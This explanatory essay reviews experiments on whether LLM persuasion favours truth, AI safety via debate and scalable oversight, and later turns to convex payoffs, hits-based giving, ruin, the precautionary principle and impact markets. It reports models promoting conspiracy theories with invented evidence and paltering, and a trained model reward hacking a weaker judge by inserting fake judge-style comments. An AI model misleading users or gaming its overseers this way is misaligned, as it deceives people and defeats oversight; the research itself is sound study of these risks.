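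It is a little surprising that bunking still worked at all. Costello and colleagues think the LLM was *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. An LLM arguing that governments secretly spray the population could truthfully say that aircraft have released chemicals to make clouds rain, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. Alexander claims that logic, done properly, can only prove true things, but that offers little protection when every statement is true and the listener makes the bad inference.

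The earlier formula for releasing a tool can be used to estimate the instruction's effect. Suppose that moving belief one point towards the truth does as much good as moving it one point away does harm. With the standard model, release does more good than harm if at least 48% of users want to debunk. With the instruction, the threshold falls to 4.6/(4.6 + 11.0), or about 29%. This makes the LLM an asymmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, but only for users who can't remove the instruction. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can delete the instruction, or retrain the model as the researchers did for Study 1.

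Study 3 is also weaker evidence than the other studies. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), described its three experiments as preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plans in advance. The later version says that Study 3 had no registration of its own and labels its results exploratory. However, Study 3 changed only the instruction, and the effect was large.

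### Newer models and public posts

Study 4 tested four newer models with their developers' default safeguards in place and allowed them to invent evidence. Three readily promoted the theories, while the fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against them regardless of its instructions.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of its promoting claims rated false |
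|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

When told to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Bunking therefore changed belief slightly more than debunking for two models, while debunking changed it more for the third. Among the three willing models, the one that lied least raised belief most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but lying more did not guarantee persuading more.

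Participants in Study 4 also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. On this measure, Costello and colleagues did find a large truth advantage. After debunking, the proportion of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking by Claude or Grok, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points with either model, and neither increase was statistically significant.

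Among conversations in which the LLM followed instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as bunking did. Across all conversations, the ratio was 28, but mostly because GPT-5.2's refusals nearly cancelled the other models' effects, which left the average bunking effect close to zero.

The gap in posting was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved in the LLM's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. But nobody in the study actually posted anything, and people who are already enthusiastic about a theory may be less cautious than these uncertain participants.

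### Questions with known answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. The questions were hard enough that people did about as well as they would by guessing. Each participant answered all 30, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of them with an adviser whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. The researchers used the fifth, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant, to test how much influence the adviser had.

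In Experiment 1, participants learned the right answer after every conversation. The LLM persuaded the participant in 95% of the final conversations when it had been right all four times before, in 80% when it had been right twice, and in 61% when it had been wrong every time. In Experiment 2, participants never learned the right answers, and the LLM's track record made little difference, with corresponding figures of 90%, 88% and 89%.

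Experiment 3 tested both conditions together and made persuasion harder. The final question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the LLM argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, an LLM that had always been right persuaded 67% of participants to abandon the correct answer, compared with 21% for an LLM that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants learned to distrust an inaccurate LLM only when someone else told them that it had been wrong.

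The first two experiments showed no truth advantage in the final conversation. In Experiment 1, the LLM did slightly better with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%), but the difference was not significant. Those final questions were the ones participants had felt least sure about. When Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations of all four experiments, LLMs succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. They estimated that this gap grew with confidence, from about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer to 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

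Nearly all of the gap came from people who started with the right answer. An LLM could talk 82% of them out of it when they were 50% confident, but only 60% when they were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference for people who started with a wrong answer. The LLM could talk 83% of them out of it at 50% confidence and 77% at 90% confidence. A plausible explanation is that people who are confident and right often know why they are right, and can use that knowledge to spot flaws in the argument.

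These estimates give a value for p if we assume that half of the listeners start out right and that an adviser argues against whatever each of them believes. Among people who are 50% confident, 18% of those who started right stay right and 83% of those who started wrong change their minds, so 50.5% finish with the right answer. At 90% confidence, 58.5% do. The illustrative 0.52 in the arithmetic of repeated contests lies between the two. But only 21% of the participants' initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so roughly one answer in nine was both confident and right.

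The advantage of true claims also depended on conversation. In one part of Experiment 3, the LLM only displayed a message stating which answer was correct, with no explanation. Over the first four questions, which came without feedback, these messages persuaded people 25% of the time when true and 32% of the time when false, compared with 81% and 48% for full conversations. This supports the idea that argument helps by giving people something to examine. Worryingly, although the unhelpful LLM's false claims met more resistance in the same experiment, participants were just as ready to believe it on the final question. They had caught some of its errors but had not concluded that it was unreliable.

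In Experiment 4, some participants got a human adviser and others got GPT-5. The human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 was therefore about as persuasive with false answers as the human advisers were with true ones.

The human advisers' truth advantage was largest when they had to argue against their own first answer, with figures of 74% for true claims and 26% for false ones. When they argued for what they had originally believed, the figures were 56% and 43%. People seem to be bad at defending claims they think are false, which is different from true claims being easier to defend.

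LLMs may have a similar weakness. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the true answer was generally also the one the LLM would have given if asked neutrally. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that LLMs argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. If that explains the truth advantage, the advantage would disappear on any question where the LLM had learned the wrong answer.

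### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments agree better than they first seem to. Both teams found almost no advantage for true claims among people with low confidence. Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose belief was between 25 and 75, on a scale where 50 means undecided and 100 means certain. A belief of 75 corresponds to a confidence of about 50% on Jones's scale, so they left out everyone in the range where Jones and colleagues found a substantial advantage.

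It also matters whether the advantage comes from the listener or the speaker, because a different speaker may not have the same advantage. When confident people resist a false argument, the advantage comes from the listener. With GPT-5.2's refusals, the effect of the truthfulness instruction and the human advisers' trouble with insincere arguments, it comes from the speaker. Jones and colleagues found some of this speaker advantage too. Their LLMs gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations where it was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 where it was true. Without the conversations in which the LLM gave up, the pooled truth advantage fell to just below statistical significance, although the effect of confidence became stronger.

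Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 suggest that a developer who selects only for persuasiveness could easily get a very convincing model that is wrong more often. The team found that LLMs change political opinions mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information, and that the training and prompting methods that made LLMs more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In 2026, another team led by Hackenburg reported that LLMs were at least as persuasive as expert human debaters.

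In all of these experiments, one speaker argued and nobody answered. This falls well short of Alexander's conditions for a debate, in which an opponent can bring up evidence the first speaker left out.

### Two models and a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems debate each other to help people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do, a problem researchers now call *scalable oversight*. In the simplest version, both systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning.

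The proposal in *AI safety via debate* rests on the claim that, in the debates it describes, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The opposite worry is that a false claim takes ten minutes to make up and two hours to refute. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The paper treats whether it is harder as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

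In theory, persuasion could favour true claims. Suppose a debate runs for 20 turns, with 10 possible statements at each turn. No judge could check all 10²⁰ possible exchanges, but if a debater's answer is wrong, a perfect opponent can always choose a reply that keeps the error exposed. After 20 turns, the dispute has narrowed to one small point, so the judge only has to read 20 statements and check that point.

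A judge with limited time who reads a single proof can settle questions in the complexity class NP, those whose answers have short proofs. If the same judge hears two perfect debaters, they can settle any question in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Two AI agents each argued for a digit by revealing pixels to a simple classifier, which received no other part of the image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't invent any, so the experiment was closer to Costello's truthfulness instruction than to an open argument.

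*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's main advantage over people will probably be facts it has learned about the world rather than computing power. This leaves a further gap in the theory, because a judge can check a step in a calculation but may have no way to check the result of an experiment that only the AI system knows about.

### Tests with hidden texts and without them

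Most early tests of debate used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long story, and the judge saw only the quotes they chose. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared human debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Judges did better with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in those human consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence, which is hard to do when an opponent can quote it.

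In 2024, Khan and colleagues got a similar result with LLMs as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But in consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent, better persuaders had less of an advantage when arguing for the truth. This is probably the best evidence for debate from that period, because it suggests that having an opponent can make persuasive skill helpful instead of dangerous.

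Kenton and colleagues also tested debate in 2024, but included tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on those tasks. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge parts of a text it couldn't otherwise read. That is useful, but a supervisor of advanced AI will often have all the material and not understand it.

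### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano had people debate counterintuitive physics questions and found that a dishonest debater can make an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of plausible steps with a mistake somewhere that neither side can locate. Suppose one step in 1,000 is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but can only guess which step to attack, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge checks that step, finds no mistake, and sides with the dishonest debater.

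One earlier remedy was cross-examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater may erase the opponent's memory of the current argument and ask whether some proposition is true or false, and the answer counts in the main debate. This catches debaters who change their story to suit each question. It doesn't help when neither debater knows where the mistake is, because the dishonest one then has no story to change.

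In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the honest side no longer has to find the mistake in an argument. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true. If the estimator gives each step of a 1,000-step argument a 99.9% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator has then cast doubt on the conclusion without pointing to any particular step. The prover can dispute an estimate, which moves the debate to that smaller claim, but it can't gain much by this if it doesn't know where the mistake is.

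The drawback is that a correct argument with 1,000 delicate steps also gets 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that honesty wins only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions aren't overturned by small changes in the estimates. Michael and colleagues had suggested the more modest safeguard of asking judges for probabilities instead of verdicts. Judges can then report that they can't tell, so they don't have to reward an argument for being too long to check.

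### The newest debate results

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in three short turns each. Neither side had a hidden text. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate and then judged the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

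Judges had only two possible answers, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have produced part of the 16-point gain, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages fit a group of about 92 judges, which is too few to clearly distinguish 57.6% from guessing. The experiment gives good evidence that debate weakens false beliefs, but less evidence that it leads people to true ones.

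When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after the debate, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. This fits Alexander's idea of averaging many independent readings, since people's judgments are no longer independent once they have talked to each other.

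LLM judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B is a small model, and its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven copies of one model did no better than panels of three.

When panels of copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority who were right gave up the correct answer more often (25.8% in panels of three) than judges in the minority who were wrong adopted it (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so adding more of them adds little independent judgment.

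In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of including debate in a model's training. Developers often train an LLM by having another LLM judge its answers and rewarding the ones the judge approves. This risks *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Kenton and colleagues used a judge weaker than the model being trained and mathematics problems with known answers, which they used only to measure accuracy.

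Without an opponent, the model soon learned to cheat by inserting comments into its solutions that were made to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and was rewarded with whatever share of the judge's votes the solution lost. The cheating largely disappeared and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

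In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge, which was biased towards length, sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting the critic to 150 words, but the limit also kept it from fully explaining subtle errors. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotes from the solution, and the judge tended to believe them, though accuracy fell less when the other side could reply. They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether that verdict was for or against the solution, but the critic learned this only slowly. They think debate training will teach players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

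Restrictions may not be enough if the critic knows no more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky and colleagues, tested critics without special training and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a game of finding hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in skill, debate gave the weaker side the best chance of successfully overseeing the stronger one, but in every game that chance fell as the gap grew.

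### Building the advantage in

In most of these experiments, the truth advantage depended on an instruction, a word limit, feedback, or a chance to reply, all of which a designer could change. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has sketched several tools for "collective epistemics", the ways a society works out what is true. Each tool would make honesty more rewarding or deception less rewarding, and the experiments give some idea of which are likely to work.

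One of Forethought's sketches is reliability tracking, which would let a reader look up how often a person or organisation has been right about a topic. Jones's experiments are a strong argument for it. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and with feedback it became much less persuasive. But the experimenters knew all the answers, whereas a real tracker would have to rely on claims that someone has since settled, so it would be least useful for questions that stay open for decades. A speaker could also build up a good record on easy questions and use it to win trust on a hard one.

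Forethought also proposes community notes for the whole internet, which would show misleading content alongside context that many different readers find helpful. Costello's corrections suggest that such notes could work very well if they arrive quickly and answer the specific claims. A related proposal, provenance tracing, would show where a claim came from. This should expose invented evidence, which made up much of what Grok and Gemini said when promoting conspiracies. It would do little against paltering, because a misleading selection of true facts can have good sources. Rhetoric highlighting, which would flag persuasive but misleading sentences, is meant to catch paltering. It may also be the hardest to build, because when Jones and colleagues sorted conversations by persuasive tactic, human coders agreed least about which statements were misleading.

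The last of these sketches is a plan to test AI systems for epistemic virtues, such as avoiding bias, flattery and manipulation, and to publish the results. Study 4 shows why buyers would need these results. All four models were among the most advanced of their time, and a customer could not have predicted from their general ability that one would refuse to promote a conspiracy theory and three would agree.

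It is less certain that customers would choose the honest model. Costello's participants preferred the LLM that misled them, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in Jones's experiments. A developer who trains a model on its users' approval faces the same problem as Kenton's judge does when there is no critic. Published tests would help most with buyers who already want accuracy but can't easily check it, such as newspapers and hospitals.

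## Limited losses and open-ended gains

In the experiments on debate, designers could often build in an advantage for the truth. Someone planning a project can similarly build in a lopsided payoff. They can limit the loss while leaving the gain open by staking a small sum, keeping the option to stop, or taking only reversible steps.

A project that costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of returning 50 has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = +4. A donor who backs ten independent projects of this kind spends 10 units and has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one success, which would pay for all ten and leave 40 units over. In the other 35% of cases the donor loses all 10 units, which is the most they can lose.

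The option to stop after a pilot reduces the loss further. If a pilot costing 0.2 exposes half of the projects that would fail, the donor pays the remaining 0.8 only 55% of the time. The average cost falls from 1 to 0.64, so a budget of 10 covers about 15 projects instead of 10, and the chance of at least one success rises to 79%.

### Convexity and optionality

*Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (Taleb, 2012) sets out a general theory of payoffs with limited losses and open-ended gains. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, also develops the theory in his book *Antifragile*. He argues that trial and error works only when the errors do little harm and the successes bring large gains. He uses this to explain how trial and error could have led to the many inventions credited to it and to luck, given that luck alone can't produce gains on average and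 errors also cause plane crashes.

Taleb's most everyday example is a cook making hummus, who adds a spice, tastes the result, and keeps the change only if it is an improvement. The worst outcome is a spoiled bowl. Taleb calls this *optionality*, because the cook can keep the result but does not have to, just as the holder of a financial option has the right but not the obligation to trade. He thinks early antimicrobial drugs came from the same method, when researchers such as Domagk tried hundreds of dyes without much idea of how they might work.

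Payoffs of this kind are *convex*, which means that their graph curves or bends upwards. For any convex function f and any uncertain outcome X, Jensen's inequality states that

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

In words, the average of the payoffs is at least as large as the payoff of the average outcome. The cook's payoff is roughly f(x) = max(x, 0), since she keeps improvements and throws the rest away. If X is +10 or −10 with equal odds, the average outcome is 0, which has a payoff of 0, but the average payoff is 5. Widening the spread to +20 or −20 leaves the average outcome at 0 but doubles the average payoff to 10. When outcomes follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the average payoff is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so it grows in proportion to the uncertainty.

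E[max(X, 0)] is also the formula for the upside U. Someone who can freely discard every bad result gets all of U and none of the downside D, so more variance can only help them. Taleb calls things that gain from disorder in this way *antifragile*. Air travel has the opposite asymmetry, because a surprise can delay a flight by hours but rarely makes it arrive much earlier.

Taleb recommends running as many cheap trials as possible. With a budget of 10, a donor can raise the expected return from 50 to 100 either by halving the cost of each project or by finding projects with twice the chance of success. He thinks cutting the cost is usually easier, at least in fields where cause and effect are unclear. He also prefers short commitments with frequent chances to exit, and says five consecutive one-year options are worth far more than a single five-year option.

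He overstates the case in saying that one large stake has a lower expected return than many small ones. This is true if the prize stays the same however small the stake. If the prize shrinks in proportion to the stake, putting all 10 units into one project has the same expected gain of 40 as putting one unit into each of ten, but a 90% chance of losing everything instead of 35%. Some projects also need a minimum size to work. A drug trial with four patients is cheap, but it will miss most real effects.

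Critics have told Taleb that his advice amounts to buying lottery tickets. He replies that lotteries are overpriced and have a known top prize, whereas nobody knows the upper limit on what research can discover. Even so, a particular project can be a bad bet if its chance of success is too low. If the chance in the example were 1% instead of 10%, the loss would still be capped at 1, but the expected value would be −0.5. The project needs at least a 2% chance to break even, and a donor may find it hard to tell 1% from 10%.

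### Hits-based giving

Philanthropists call the same reasoning *hits-based giving*, after a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The essay compared certainly preventing 500 deaths with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspects that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, as they do for venture capital profits. If so, a funder should be willing to support work that is more than 90% likely to fail, and shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement beforehand.

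Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving more than a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledges that people may remember these cases only because they succeeded. He answers, in part, that he didn't have a huge number of donors to choose from, since each would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue.

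In a talk for Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky described making ten big bets of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one does very well. If each bet has a 10% chance of success, ten bets produce exactly one success 39% of the time and none 35% of the time, so a funder could make ten sensible grants and have no successes. A study of hits-based giving would therefore need a long list of grants. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, wanted better evidence and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out such a study.

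Karnofsky also notes that his examples show how large an impact was, not whether it was good. One is the money American conservatives spent on changing the legal profession, which a liberal would regard as a very successful way of doing harm. Wildeford describes the approach as one in which 90% of grants have zero impact. Losses are capped under this description because it assumes that a failed grant only wastes money.

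Karnofsky doesn't rely entirely on this assumption, since he considers the worst plausible case as well. He also rules out deception and coercion, however good the cause, because he thinks people convinced of their own unusual ideas have done a great deal of harm that way.

### What a good record can show

If each of the ten projects also has a 1% chance of doing 600 units of harm, its expected value falls by 6, from +4 to −2. Yet, as in the more dangerous version of the lamp trial, the donor will probably see no such harm, because the chance that all ten projects avoid it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

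Ten projects without a disaster are weak evidence that disasters are rare. If each project had a 26% chance of ending in disaster, a run of ten without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The projects are worth backing only if the chance of disaster is below 4/600, or about 0.67%. A donor would need to see roughly 450 projects in a row without a disaster to rule out a higher chance with 95% confidence. Someone who initially thought the projects were equally likely to be harmless or to carry the 1% risk should still think, after ten without a disaster, that there is a 47% chance they carry it.

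Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this mistake the Russian roulette fallacy, because a revolver with many chambers isn't safe just because it didn't go off last time.

Donors can learn more by pooling their records. A hundred donors with ten projects each would see about ten disasters between them, and would soon notice that they were losing on average. But this works only if the other donors can continue after a disaster and record it.

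### Ruin

*Ruin* is a loss that nobody can recover from. A gambler who loses his whole fortune can't keep betting, and an extinct species can't return. Mathematicians call ruin an absorbing barrier because a process that reaches it stops there, whatever its prospects were.

The average outcome is a poor guide to bets of this kind. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of increasing the player's fortune by 10% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. Each round multiplies the expected fortune by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. After 100 rounds, the expected fortune is about 5,000 times the original, but the chance of having anything left is only 37%. After 500 rounds, the expected fortune is more than a billion billion times the original, and the chance of having anything left is below 1%.

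The averages are correct, but a few players become extremely rich while nearly all the others end up with nothing. A thousand gamblers could expect to do very well if they agreed to share their winnings. When humanity bets its own survival, it is like a gambler playing alone, who can't expect to do well.

Taleb and colleagues point out that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin can look reasonable each time someone takes it, because the argument for taking it once also applies the next time. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is above 99%. They conclude that people should treat any risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Ruin is inevitable only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink too quickly. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, starting at one in ten thousand, the total chance of ruin would never reach two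 in ten thousand.

They also argue that permanent destruction is an infinite harm, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. The problem is that this makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin as bad as a one-in-two chance. In The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), Steven Novella says he would go ahead with a hypothetical experiment that could lead to cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth.

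The *precautionary principle*, in the version that Taleb and colleagues defend, applies when an action might cause severe harm to the public or the environment, unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. Under the principle, nobody should take the action until the people proposing it show that it is safe. The principle covers only *systemic* harm, which can spread through a whole system and can't be undone. For *local* harm, they think people should weigh the possible harm against the benefits in the ordinary way. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't spread to other pedestrians, who may even learn from it.

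Taleb and his colleagues treat small-scale nuclear power as a local risk. An accident could be terrible, but its effects would be limited in area, and researchers have studied the risks for a long time. They treat genetically modified crops as a systemic risk because the crops can cross with wild plants, nobody can then recall the new genes, and farmers plant the same few varieties over enormous areas. This distinction is consistent with Taleb's enthusiasm for trial and error, which depends on keeping errors small. They also want barriers that stop a failure in one place from spreading, and they would rather remove a source of danger than add a new technology to counteract it.

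Uncertainty makes a bet more valuable if its losses are capped, but more dangerous if they aren't. If outcomes follow a normal distribution around zero and anything below −30 means ruin, the chance of ruin is 0.13% with a standard deviation of 10. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 raises it to 6.7%, about fifty times as much, while the average outcome stays the same. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people who distrust climate models should favor more caution about the climate, since a less reliable model leaves a greater chance of disaster.

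### The risk of doing nothing

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle predates this version of it. Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including regulation and inaction, so a rule against risky steps forbids all of them. He thinks people overlook this because they dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new, and because many of them assume that nature is benign.

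Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Their narrower principle avoids paralysis in most cases, because most options risk only local harm. It gives much less guidance when acting and not acting could both end in ruin.

In *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the economist Jayson Lusk compared the precautionary argument against genetically modified crops to an experiment without a control group. He asked how the risks of genetic modification compare with those of other ways of breeding plants. He then took another writer's summary of the argument and replaced the harms with benefits. If a small daily chance of a disastrous crop adds up to near certainty, so does a small daily chance of an enormously beneficial one. The two cases aren't quite alike, since ruin would end all later benefits, whereas a crop that nobody develops this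 year can still be developed next year, though some people may go hungry in the meantime.

Novella adds that without these crops farmers would rely more on other methods, which have their own drawbacks in the land, fertiliser and pesticides they use. Taleb and colleagues liken the famine argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy, and note that the United States turns more than 40% of its maize into ethanol fuel.

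The two sides also disagree about biology. Novella expects any harm to stay local, because even ecosystems that suffer badly from invasive species eventually settle into a new balance. Taleb and colleagues don't think they need to be biologists to judge the risk, any more than a probabilist needs to be a carpenter to analyse roulette. Probability theory is enough for roulette because the possible outcomes are known, but finding out whether a modified maize plant could ruin the world's ecosystems at all takes knowledge of biology.

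Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case against inaction for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day as things are. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

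(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, x would have to be below a third.

This calculation treats the death of everyone as several billion individual deaths, which is the view of ruin that Taleb and colleagues reject. Bostrom says he counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this restriction reckless. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

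Waiting also carries risks, and it needn't be permanent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, delay prolongs exposure to other dangers but gives people time to make AGI safer. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of ruin each year, waiting another year improves the odds of survival as long as it cuts the risk from deployment by more than about 0.1 percentage points. In Bostrom's timing model, which also counts the people who would die during the delay, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

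### Losses that fall on other people

Consent matters in much smaller gambles too, because capping a backer's loss may leave someone else to bear the rest. Suppose a project's value to the world, X, is equally likely to be +10 or −30. Its expected value is −10, so nobody should carry it out. But if a prize pays the value of any benefit and nothing for harm, the backer receives max(X, 0), which averages +5.

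The prize also rewards backers for making the project riskier. If they change the outcomes to +30 and −50, the world's expected loss is still 10, but the expected value of the prize rises to 15. The extra variance helps the backers for the same reason it helps Taleb's cook. Unlike the cook, who can throw her failures away, the backers leave theirs for others to deal with.

*Impact markets* are a proposal to pay for charity in roughly this way. Scott Alexander compares them to venture capital in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*. Someone with a plan to end malaria in Senegal, for example, sells shares in the project to investors hoping for a profit. If the plan works, a foundation buys the shares from the investors, who then make their profit.

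Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, object that shares in a disastrous project are worth nothing, the same as shares in a useless one. Investors might therefore pay a high price for a project that all of them expect to do more harm than good. Ordinary philanthropy has a milder version of this problem, since a bad project needs only one donor who likes it. An impact market adds to the danger because the project might turn out well by luck and attract a buyer afterwards.

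Sceptics can't correct the price by betting against the project. A commenter on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post gave an example. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well, and its shares would then be worth $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today. Anyone who sells them short for less than that will lose money on average, even though they are right that the project is harmful. Cautious foundations don't help much either, because the price depends on the most that any future buyer will pay.

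People who set up the market have the same incentive if they can later sell shares in that work, so Ofer and Cotton-Barratt want donors to pay for it only in advance. They tentatively thought that launching an impact market in 2022 would do more harm than good, but saw great potential in the idea if someone could solve the problem.

Denis Drescher and his colleagues, who were building an impact market, replied that prizes and ordinary financial markets already have this flaw. They also expected large benefits. A hits-based funder who hopes that 10% of projects will succeed could wait and evaluate only the successes, which would be a tenth of the work. But the flaw is just as serious when other systems share it, and it would matter more in a market that funded dangerous research than in one that funded bed nets.

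### Making backers pay for harm

One remedy is for buyers to pay no more for a project than its expected value before it began. The project with outcomes of +10 and −30 would then earn nothing, even if it went well. In a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, Drescher describes such a measure, called "attributed impact", but says he isn't confident that his solutions are sufficient. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think many buyers would follow the simpler rule of paying for whatever results they like. Even a careful buyer who knows a project went well may overestimate how promising it looked at the start.

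Another proposal is to make backers post collateral, which they lose if the project does harm. A deposit of 10 is enough to deter people from backing the project with even odds, because a 50% chance of losing it cancels the expected gain of 5. Rare disasters require much larger deposits. The project that costs 1 and has a 1% chance of doing 600 units of harm is worth +4 to a backer who doesn't pay for the harm, so the deposit would have to exceed 400 to deter them. Few backers could afford to deposit 400 times a project's cost, and harmless projects would need the same deposit unless someone could tell which projects are dangerous.

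Insurance spreads this burden. James Payor suggested requiring cover that pays out if a project turns out to be harmful, with insurers posting the collateral. A fair premium for a 1% chance of losing 600 is 6, which raises the cost of the project from 1 to 7. Investors would turn it down because its expected return is 5. Cover for a harmless project would cost almost nothing.

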